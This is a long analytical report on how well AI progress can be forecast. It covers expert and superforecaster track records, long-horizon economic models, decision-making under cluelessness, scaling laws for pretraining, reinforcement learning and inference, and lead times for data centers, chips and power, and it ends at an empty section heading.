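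Each forecast received a Brier score, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The "base rate" columns below show the score from forecasting the true overall frequency of change for every country, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
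|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

On nuclear weapons, specialists' 25-year forecasts were better than the base rate by a factor of two. Specialists gave an average probability of 72% to cases where a country acquired them and 9% to cases where it did not, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. When specialists put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for everyone else. On borders, expertise made no difference, and errors grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

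One forecaster's notes from 1997 suggest how the nuclear specialists forecast well. The forecaster wrote that many states could build a bomb but strong pressures deterred most of them, and that the places to worry about were South Asia and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues think that asking a few questions might reproduce much of this judgment, such as whether a country has an active weapons program, whether it feels its existence is threatened, and whether an alliance could reassure it or sanctions could sway it. Weapons programs take years and leave traces. Presumably the AI questions that experts can answer well are also about slow, visible projects, though nobody has run the equivalent study.

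The evidence is fragile, as Tetlock and colleagues concede. All the successful nuclear forecasts concern India, Pakistan and North Korea. They admit to "loading the methodological dice" by asking easy questions in a quiet period of history. The specialists also put the chance of nuclear war over ten years at 5%, while the generalists put it at 13%. If one had broken out before 2007, the specialists' Brier score on that question would have been 0.85, worse than the generalists' 0.73.

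Two results are useful to planners whatever the subject. The average of several people's forecasts was more accurate than most of the individual forecasts, and the gain was largest at 25 years. Forecasters also tended to underestimate how risk accumulates. If an event has the same chance *f* in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 10% chance over five years becomes 41% over 25. Most forecasters who gave 10% or more for the shorter period gave a figure for the longer period that was below the formula's result.

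### Simple models of the economy

Economists have far more data than researchers who study nuclear weapons, and they can test a forecasting method by applying it to data up to some past date and comparing its forecasts with what followed. Lunsford and West (2026) ran such tests for ten economic variables in many countries in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). They found simple models whose forecast ranges were reasonably well calibrated at 10 and even 25 years.

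The right model depends on how the variable behaves. Growth in income per person is roughly stationary, meaning that it fluctuates around a stable average. For variables like this, a first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1), worked well at both forecast horizons. It assumes that next year's value will be the long-run average plus a fixed fraction of this year's deviation from it, plus a random shock. A more elaborate model built from slow cycles in the data did about equally well. Interest rates, by contrast, can drift away from their earlier levels and not return. For variables like these, the best model was a random walk, in which next year's value is this year's value plus a random shock. The forecast is therefore the present value, with a range around it that widens every year.

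In the 2024 version of the paper, Lunsford and West tested this on 136 data series, each covering roughly 150 years. They fitted each model to the first 48 years, forecast the average value over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward a year and repeated the process. Each forecast was a range meant to contain the outcome 68% of the time. For the stationary variables, the AR(1) ranges typically contained it 70% of the time at 10 years and 66% at 25. For the wandering variables, the corresponding figures for the random walk were 70% and 72%, though the results at 25 years varied a lot between series. No model was reliable at 50 years.

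This is the most encouraging result in the literature, but it concerns the width of a range, and a model can pass the test with a range too wide for any planner to use. The forecasts are for averages over a decade or more, so a finance ministry can use them to estimate roughly how fast the economy will grow but not to predict the next recession. There is also less independent evidence than the length of the series suggests, since 150 years of data contain only about four separate 25-year periods to test after the initial 48 years.

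Choosing the wrong kind of model can make long-range forecasts very inaccurate. When Lunsford and West treated the wandering variables as random scatter around a fixed average, their 10-year ranges contained the outcome only 13% of the time. AI forecasters face the same choice, because the growth rate of spending on AI computers might return to a long-run average or might wander, and a few years of data can't show which. The ECI trend from the first section covers about two years, while Lunsford and West required about 48 years of history before making any forecast.

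### What has happened to forecasts of AI

Early forecasts of AI were far too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Forecasts scored in recent years have mostly underestimated AI progress.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest set of long-range forecasts, which comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament brought together specialists in various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with the best records in earlier tournaments about world events. There was good reason to expect superforecasters to do well. In data that Open Philanthropy published from one of those earlier tournaments, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance a year before a question closed,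 while superforecasters did substantially better and were about as accurate at a year as at four months. Karger and colleagues paid both groups to spend four months exchanging their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group persuaded the other much.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored the questions that had come due by the summer of 2025. Four concerned AI: the best scores on three benchmarks, and whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of these four an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Across all subjects, the two groups were about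 equally accurate, so their scores give little reason to trust one over the other about the rest of the century.

The institute had a similar experience with a later panel on biological risks. Most of the experts thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments until after 2030, but a model had already done so by the spring of 2025, so they were wrong about what AI could already do. The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, but many of its questions cannot be scored until 2030 or later.

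In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR describes a forecast she came to regret after only about a month. On January 14, 2026, the best AI model had a time horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks. The horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate it would reach just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that progress had recently sped up, so she set her median forecast higher, at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

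In February, METR estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Even at the old doubling rate, horizons would reach roughly 35 hours by December, close to the top of Cotra's range. Her new guess was over 100 hours. She kept her earlier estimate of a 10% chance that AI would take over all AI research by the end of the year, but wrote that for the first time she saw no solid trend to rule it out.

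Cotra's forecast has a date, a number, a probability range and an obvious baseline, so it avoids nearly every fault that Muehlhauser found in the old forecasts. It may still be impossible to score properly, because METR was running out of tasks long enough to test the models. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than Cotra's whole range for December. She doubted that her colleagues could build harder tasks fast enough to keep measuring the models through the end of the year.

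### Whether planners can correct for the errors

If recent forecasts of AI capability have been too low, a planner might correct for this by doubling the next one. Two examples suggest that factor. The old ECI trend in the first section underestimated later progress by half, and Cotra's revised guess for 2026 implies nearly twice as much progress as her original forecast, measured in doublings of the time horizon.

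One reason is that these errors aren't independent. The ECI forecast, the Olympiad and Cotra's time horizons all reflect the same few years of fast progress, and Cotra's revision is only a guess. A correction fitted to this period would be as likely to fail the out-of-sample test as the trends it is meant to fix. It would have made the already large error in Simon's forecast larger. Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Cotra had already adjusted upward in January, so a planner who doubled her new figure might be correcting an error she had just removed.

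Forecasters also err in different directions on different subjects. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, the same people overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by about six percentage points over 25 years and underestimated border changes by about three. If experts underestimate how well AI will do on tests, it doesn't follow that they also underestimate how quickly hospitals will adopt it.

Widening a forecast's range is safer than shifting its center. The recent record is a good reason to allow for much faster progress than the median forecast, and the older record is a good reason to plan for slow progress too. Forecasters can also revise often, as Cotra did, but revisions are little help to a government that has already committed the money for a reactor.

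### Cluelessness about distant effects

Even if planners knew to the month when AI would reach each level of ability, they might still not know what to do. In the three-strategy example from the previous section, they could use a forecast to judge which column of the table is likely, but not to work out the payoffs in the cells. Those payoffs depend on everything that follows from the action, including effects long after the forecast ends.

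In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that one kind of ignorance about distant effects, which she calls simple cluelessness, is harmless. If you help a stranger across the road, you slightly change the timing of other people's days, and eventually which children are born. The consequences over centuries may be enormous, but you have no more reason to expect them to be good than bad, so the possibilities cancel out and you can ignore them.

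Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons on both sides of a decision and no clear way to weigh them. Suppose a foundation funds research on making AI models follow instructions more reliably. This should prevent accidents. It also makes the models more useful, which attracts investment and may speed up development before anyone is ready. It might instead help careful companies win customers from careless ones. Each effect is plausible and would have large consequences, and the foundation can't assume they cancel out, because they aren't symmetrical.

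Suppose the research has a near-term benefit of 10 and a distant effect of either +1,000 or −1,000, with a probability *p* that the distant effect is good. The expected value is 10 + 1,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*), which is positive if *p* is above 0.495. If the foundation can only say that *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6, the expected value could be anywhere from −190 to +210. The near-term benefit, the only part anyone can forecast, hardly affects the result.

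Bayesians reply that the foundation should act on its best estimate of *p*. If that estimate is 0.51, the research is worth funding. This is consistent, but the decision depends on a difference between 0.49 and 0.51 that no evidence supports, and the foundation might well arrive at a different estimate next week.

Another reply is to ignore the distant effects and act on those we can foresee. Most people and governments do this, and it at least gives an answer. Critics object that it leaves out most of what is at stake merely because that is hard to estimate. The reply is more convincing if effects fade with time, as those of most decisions seem to. If the foundation hadn't paid for the research, someone else might have done it two years later, and by 2050 the difference could be negligible. But this defense is weakest for the decisions that worry people most, such as those that might let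 one government or company gain lasting control of advanced AI.

Many longtermists, who think that effects on the far future should dominate our choices, look instead for actions whose long-run effects are more clearly good, such as preventing human extinction, or building up knowledge and money for wiser successors to use. These aims seem better than most, but uncertainty about whether the effects will be good tends to return when somebody has to choose a project. For example, training more AI experts builds up knowledge, but some of them will work for whichever company is racing hardest to develop AI.

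Uncertainty about the distant future is a smaller problem in practice than in philosophy for most planners, because their job is limited. An energy ministry has to supply reliable electricity through the 2030s at a tolerable price, and it can judge reactors by that standard without predicting what happens in the year 2500. A foundation that wants to improve the whole future of humanity can't leave the distant future out of its decisions.

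## Scaling laws and what more compute reliably buys

Planners who can't forecast when AI will reach some level of ability may still be able to forecast what a given amount of computing will achieve. AI companies need such forecasts before every large training run, because they can usually afford to train a model of that size only once. They make these forecasts using scaling laws, the fitted formulas introduced in the first section.

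### How researchers obtain a scaling law

A language model contains a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the right token more probable. The loss measures the model's error. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

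To find a scaling law, researchers train many small models with different numbers of parameters and different amounts of text. They record each model's final loss, fit a curve to the results, and read off the loss that a much larger model should reach. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and proposed the curve that most people now use:

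*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

- *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It is above zero because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next.
- *A*/*N*^α is the penalty for having a finite model. *A* sets its size, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
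- *B*/*D*^β is the corresponding penalty for having a finite amount of text.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training compute is roughly *C* = 6*ND*. The example below uses the constants that *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated for the loss formula: *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, α = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. It starts with a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the parameters and the tokens by √10, or about 3.16.

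| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Model penalty | Text penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.974 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.0546 | 0.0493 | 1.921 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.886 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.0245 | 0.0213 | 1.863 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.053, or 2.7%. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the right token rises only from 13.9% to 14.6%. But no model can get below *E*, and the part of the loss above *E* falls by a third, from 0.157 to 0.104. Every further tenfold increase removes about a third of what is left, so the gains shrink. Even the starting point is an extrapolation, because the largest models used to fit the constants had only about 16 billion parameters.

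### One formula, several sets of advice

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a language model's loss falls as a power law as model size, training text and compute increase. Some of these trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude, and details such as the number of layers hardly mattered. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should spend extra compute mostly on bigger models. With ten times the compute, they should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers followed this approach. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and another model had 530 billion, but both trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

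Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that this was a mistake, and that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. Kaplan and colleagues had been right that loss falls predictably, but wrong about how to divide compute between model size and text. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* traces much of the disagreement to the earlier team leaving some parameters out of its count and working with small models.

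Besiroglu and colleagues, at Epoch AI, checked one of the three methods used by Hoffmann and colleagues. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered the losses of 240 training runs from the colors of the dots in a published chart. The formula fitted these losses well, but with different constants. *E* rose from 1.69 to 1.82, and the best ratio of text to model size fell from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20. A member of the original team confirmed that the team's fitting software had stopped too early. This also explained the original paper's implausibly narrow confidence intervals, which would have required about 600,000 training runs.

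The error did little damage because the original team's other two methods had already given a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which the team used for Chinchilla. The old constants would also have given a similar answer in the example above, with the first tenfold increase lowering the loss by 0.067 instead of 0.053. An engineer deciding how much text to buy would have got three different answers from these versions, but a planner who only wanted to know whether more compute would keep helping could have used any of them since 2020.

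*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the advice to increase model size and training data equally survives various deliberate changes to the data and the analysis. But this advice only covers how to get the lowest loss from a training budget. A company with millions of users also has to pay to run the model, and *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) shows that when this cost is included, the best choice is a smaller model trained on much more text. The Chinchilla formula also assumes plenty of fresh text. With a fixed amount of text, it predicts that a bigger model always has a lower loss, but real models eventually start to memorize their training text and do worse on new text.

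### How far the curve can be extended

One of the best public tests of scaling forecasts comes from Delphi, a series of open models that the Marin project trained with a single recipe. According to the page for Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, one of the smaller models in the series, the team recorded a forecast of its largest run's loss in advance, using 300 times less compute than the run. The forecast was within 0.2% of the result. The run took 10²³ operations, about a sixth of what Gopher needed in 2021, so the test involved a long extrapolation but did not reach the scale at which leading companies now work.

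The forecast's success depended on the team's method. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several ways of predicting the losses of seven Delphi runs from smaller runs. The Delphi team's forecast was off by 0.018 on average, and a plain fit of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula was off by 0.149. The second error is larger than the 0.111 drop in loss that the table above shows for a thousandfold increase in compute.

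Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show how forecasts can go so wrong. For four published sets of training runs, they searched for curves that matched the data at least as well as the curve from the standard fitting procedure, then extended them to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set. Part of the spread is because the standard procedure often misses the best fit. But in an artificial data set, even the estimates from two curves within 1% of the best possible fit differed by a factor of about 75.

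These results are compatible with Delphi's because scaling curves are so flat. By the constants in the example, a fourteenfold difference in compute changes the loss by only about 3%. A curve can therefore predict the loss of a planned run well and still be badly wrong about how much compute a given loss requires. Planners usually need the compute figure, to convert it into money and dates. If compute triples every year, a factor of 14 corresponds to 2.4 years of growth and a factor of 146 to 4.5 years.

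The formula itself may also change. *Skaling* (2026) proposes one in which model size and the amount of training text interact instead of adding separate penalties. In one data set, the new formula cut the error on the most distant models by more than 80% when fitted to a limited selection of the runs, but by only about 6% when fitted to all of them.

### From lower loss to useful ability

People want models to write working software or answer medical questions, and scores on such tasks are much less regular than loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers 66 tasks, reports that some scores rise steadily with scale, while others level off or fall.

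In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to "emergent abilities", which small models seem to lack entirely and larger ones have. The score stays near zero over a wide range of scale and then rises sharply. If abilities appear like this, planners get no warning of them from smaller models.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump can come from the way the test is marked. Suppose an answer has five tokens and earns credit only if all five are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of earning credit rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, so smooth improvement in the model looks like a sudden jump in the score. Others think some of the breaks are real. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) cites work that links them to loss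 thresholds, meaning that a model makes no progress on a task until its loss falls below a certain level.

The Delphi models support Schaeffer's explanation, at least in part. Below about 10²¹ operations, their scores stay close to chance, while the probabilities they give to the right answers improve smoothly. Forecasters can use those probabilities to anticipate an ability, but they have to know in advance which ability to watch. The all-or-nothing score is also often closer to what users care about, because a program with one wrong line may not run.

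### Predicting benchmark scores

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the usual way to predict a benchmark score, which is to fit one curve from compute to loss and another from loss to the score. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) describes a version that predicted a 32-billion-parameter model's scores from small models that together used 0.45% of its compute. The predictions were within three percentage points on tasks with fairly stable scores, such as choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, and less accurate on tasks with noisier scores, such as school science questions.

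Krajewski and colleagues fit the score directly to compute instead of predicting the loss first, because errors in two steps can add up. Their law is −ln *Q* = *A*/*C*^α, where *Q* is the share of correct answers, adjusted for lucky guesses, *C* is compute, and *A* and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. They tested it on models with up to 6.7 times the compute of any in the fit. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. This accuracy is good, but the extrapolation is short, and they had to leave out of the fit any model that scored within five points of chance.

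*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) finds that, on the benchmark it examines, forecasts of a larger model's performance were useful only if the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI went further with GPT-4 and predicted its average result on a set of programming problems from models with a thousandth of the compute. Larger models still sometimes did worse on individual problems.

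Researchers who can't afford to train their own series of models can study scaling using models that others have released. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) recorded predictions and checked them against models released later. The predictions were reasonably accurate, and a measure of general ability, drawn from the models' scores on other benchmarks, predicted the results better than training compute did.

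Small models' benchmark scores don't help much in predicting a larger model's score if they are all zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) therefore make the test easier in small steps. They show the model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, and measure how the score rises with the amount of help. More help raises the score much as more compute does, so they fit one surface to both and use it to predict a large model's score without help. Using Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the 10²³ model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within three points. An ordinary scaling law was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low after they added models trained with a hundred times more compute to the fit. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from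 21 points to 4.3.

The result weakens the claim that nobody can predict an ability from models that lack it. But the method needs either worked solutions or a stronger model, so it works best on problems that somebody has already solved. The main comparison also excludes cases in which every model in the family scores zero, because predicting another zero is trivial. A government worried about an ability that no existing model has is facing one of those excluded cases, and it can't check the forecast until a model has the ability.

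### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers train models further by reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time looking for a scaling law for this stage. They trained models mostly on math problems and found that the success rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

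*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*R*max − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*half/*C*)^*b*)

*C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, *R*₀ is the success rate at the start, and *R*max is the ceiling the curve approaches. *C*half is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and *b* sets how steep the curve is. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run and correctly predicted how it would continue to 100,000. They did the same with a larger model, fitting the first 16,000 hours and predicting the curve up to 45,000.

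Those are extrapolations by factors of two and about three, compared with 300 for Delphi. Khatri and colleagues also found that different training recipes have different ceilings, and that a recipe that looks better in a small run can be worse in a large one. Storing certain numbers with more decimal places raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The S-shape may well last, but a ceiling that rounding can move by nine points applies to one recipe and is little guide to reinforcement learning in general.

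Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, tested longer extrapolations in two computer games, using small networks instead of language models. Game scores were hard to predict, so they compared the trained networks on the same levels, counted the higher score as a win, and gave each network an Elo rating, as in chess. Ratings rose steadily with compute. The predicted win rates were off by about six percentage points at ten times the compute of the runs used to fit the trend, and by about eleven at a hundred times.

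An Elo rating only compares players within the group, so it doesn't show what any of them can do. Progress was also uneven in one game, Craftax, where a larger network beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, lost to it at three times that compute and won again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues think the players were giving up fighting enemies for a more rewarding skill, finding the way into a dungeon. The smaller network had seen more of the game for the same compute, and swapping skills needed no extra capacity. They doubt that any single law covers all such environments, since the result depends on how rewards are given in each one.

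### Computation at the time of use

A developer can also spend more compute when somebody uses the model, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Researchers measure success over repeated attempts by pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. Several studies have found that −ln(pass@*k*) is roughly *u*/*k*^*v*, where *u* and *v* are constants for a given model and benchmark. If a model gets 10% right with one attempt and *v* is 0.3, it gets 32% with ten attempts and 56% with a hundred. Ten independent attempts would give 65% if every problem were equally hard, but in practice the model solves the easy problems within a few attempts and needs many more for the hard ones.

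Krajewski and colleagues combined this relation with training compute and tested it on programming problems, using larger models and more attempts than those used to fit it. The average error was 2.8 percentage points. The relation is useful only where someone can tell which attempt is right, for example by running a program or checking a proof. Contracts have no such test, so a lawyer would still have to search a hundred drafts for the one good one.

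Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning often go together, and people disagree about which will drive future progress. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's published results that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from using 100 times more compute when the model is run. Such increases were feasible at first because developers started with so little compute for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning of one early reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Increasing that 10,000-fold would take 375 times the pretraining compute. Ord therefore expects most further gains from reinforcement learning to need much longer reasoning, which customers pay for every time they use the model.

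Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts part of this argument but objects that there is little data on reinforcement learning and that the methods have probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models. The cost of reaching any given level of ability also falls quickly, and reinforcement learning can teach a model tasks it couldn't do before with any amount of reasoning. Khatri and colleagues' finding that the ceilings move supports Epoch AI on the first point, since a ratio estimated from one company's early recipes is unlikely to be constant. Ord's arithmetic still shows that the rapid early growth in reinforcement learning can't continue for long.

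### What a planner gets

If a developer pretrains a model with ten times more compute, much the same recipe and enough fresh text, a careful team can closely predict how much the loss will fall. The evidence for this is better than for any AI forecast in the previous section, and it extends to about 300 times the compute of the runs used to fit the prediction. For reinforcement learning in language models, the comparable public evidence extends to only two or three times the compute of the fitted runs, and changing the recipe can alter the outcome.

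The statement still contains no dates. If compute triples every year, a tenfold increase takes about two years, but it could take ten years if investors lose patience.

A scaling law for loss doesn't by itself predict which abilities a model will have. A health ministry that wants to know whether a model with ten times the compute could read X-rays reliably needs a test of reading X-rays and results on it from several existing models. Those results have to be above chance or come with a smoother measure of progress. The resulting forecast is for performance on the test, which may differ from performance in a hospital.

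The scaling laws for repeated attempts also show one way developers can get around the kind of licensing rule discussed in the first section. Developers can make up for a smaller training run by using more compute when the model is in use, so a limit on training compute doesn't cap what a model can do.

Officials who rely on a scaling forecast, for example to plan a public computing center, can ask for the range of predictions from curves that fit the data about equally well. They can also ask how far anyone has successfully extrapolated with the same recipe and measure. If the longest successful extrapolation covers a factor of three and the plan assumes a factor of a thousand, they should build the center in stages.

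## Chips, power and money, and how far ahead they can be foreseen

Scaling laws predict the error a model will reach with a given amount of compute, but a planner who wants a date also has to know when anyone will have that much. This is easier to foresee than most things about AI, because the chips need large buildings and large power connections, which usually take years to build. Companies have to apply for permits, sign contracts and clear land long before they can train a model there.

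### Evidence on the ground

Epoch AI estimates the timelines of data center projects from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its staff note when land clearing begins and when a building gets its roof, then allow 150 days for fitting it out, or longer if the cooling or power equipment hasn't appeared. They estimate capacity partly from the cooling equipment, and these estimates could be off by a factor of two. Their estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where they knew the true cooling capacity, but that is a small sample. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

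Company accounts are another source. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. That half averages more than $100 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue in October was running at $81 billion a year. The contracts are good evidence of what Anthropic intends, but it can only honor them if its revenue keeps growing.

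The lead times below come mostly from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) and *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives the range for individual sites, and *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* gives the figures for renewable power and transmission.

| Task | Lead time |
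|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of AI chips | about 6 months |
| Building a gigawatt data center | about 2 years (individual large sites: 1 to 3.6) |
| Building a very large power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| Permitting, connecting and building a solar, wind or battery project | about 5 years |
| Building a transmission line | about 10 years |
| Expanding an existing chip factory | about 2 years |
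| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

The figure for power plants looks optimistic. Large American plants have historically taken two to six years, and Epoch AI chose the low end because it expected demand from AI to remove some of the obstacles. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that developers like natural gas because it is fairly cheap, runs all day and is quick to build. But the backlog for gas turbines now stretches into the early 2030s.

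Chips also need advanced packaging, which joins the processors to stacks of fast memory. Companies can add packaging lines faster than they can build chip factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, told investors in 2024 that it would more than double its packaging capacity that year and roughly double it again in 2025. For chip factories, time seems to be a bigger obstacle than money. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that the chip designer Nvidia could have used its 2025 earnings to cover three years of TSMC's entire investment.

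A planner can treat these lead times as rough ceilings. Most of the gigawatt data centers that will open by the end of 2028 should already be visible, or will be within months. A chip factory that nobody has started building will probably add nothing to supply before 2031. There is no physical evidence for what happens beyond that.

Even these ceilings can move. xAI opened its Colossus data center in 122 days, when one to two years was normal. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030. It now expects Hyperion to have the computing power of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison, by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of today's largest data center. Projects also fall behind schedule. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

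Spending is harder to foresee than construction, even a few months ahead. In January 2026, analysts expected Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft to invest almost $500 billion that year (Otto, 2026, *Microsoft and Meta earnings preview*). The consensus for AI investment rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026). One reason is that companies can order servers and networking equipment, which make up about 65% of Google's infrastructure spending, long after they start a building. Prices have also risen. Memory now accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so some of the extra money presumably bought no extra compute.

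### How fast the inputs are growing

These are the latest growth rates from Epoch AI:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5 times | 5 months |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times | 7 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.5 times | 20 months |

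The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and by the end of the year companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months. Its power capacity has doubled only every ten months, because newer chips perform more computation per watt.

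The growth rate of training compute is the most quoted of these figures and the hardest to check. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 6 a year (90% interval), but the largest training run it lists is for xAI's Grok 4, a July 2025 model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch has little data on closed models after early 2025, so the trend could have changed since then without outsiders noticing.

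Training compute grows when developers use more chips, better chips or longer training runs. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* describes an Epoch AI study of 500 large computing systems, which found that the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Epoch AI also estimates that training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Multiplying the three gives 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.4 ≈ 3.6, well short of 5. The gap isn't necessarily an error, because the estimates cover different periods and machines, and a company can also devote a larger share of its chips to one run, but it does mean the breakdown is only approximate.

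Longer training runs will probably be the first source of growth in training compute to run out. Chips and methods improve so quickly that a run of more than about nine months would produce a worse model than a shorter run that started later. Epoch AI expects leading developers to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Growth in training compute would then fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6, unless developers added chips faster.

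Training compute has also been growing twice as fast as the capacity of new chips, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they had 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. Soon after that, their compute could grow no faster than the world's supply of chips.

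### Extending the spending trend

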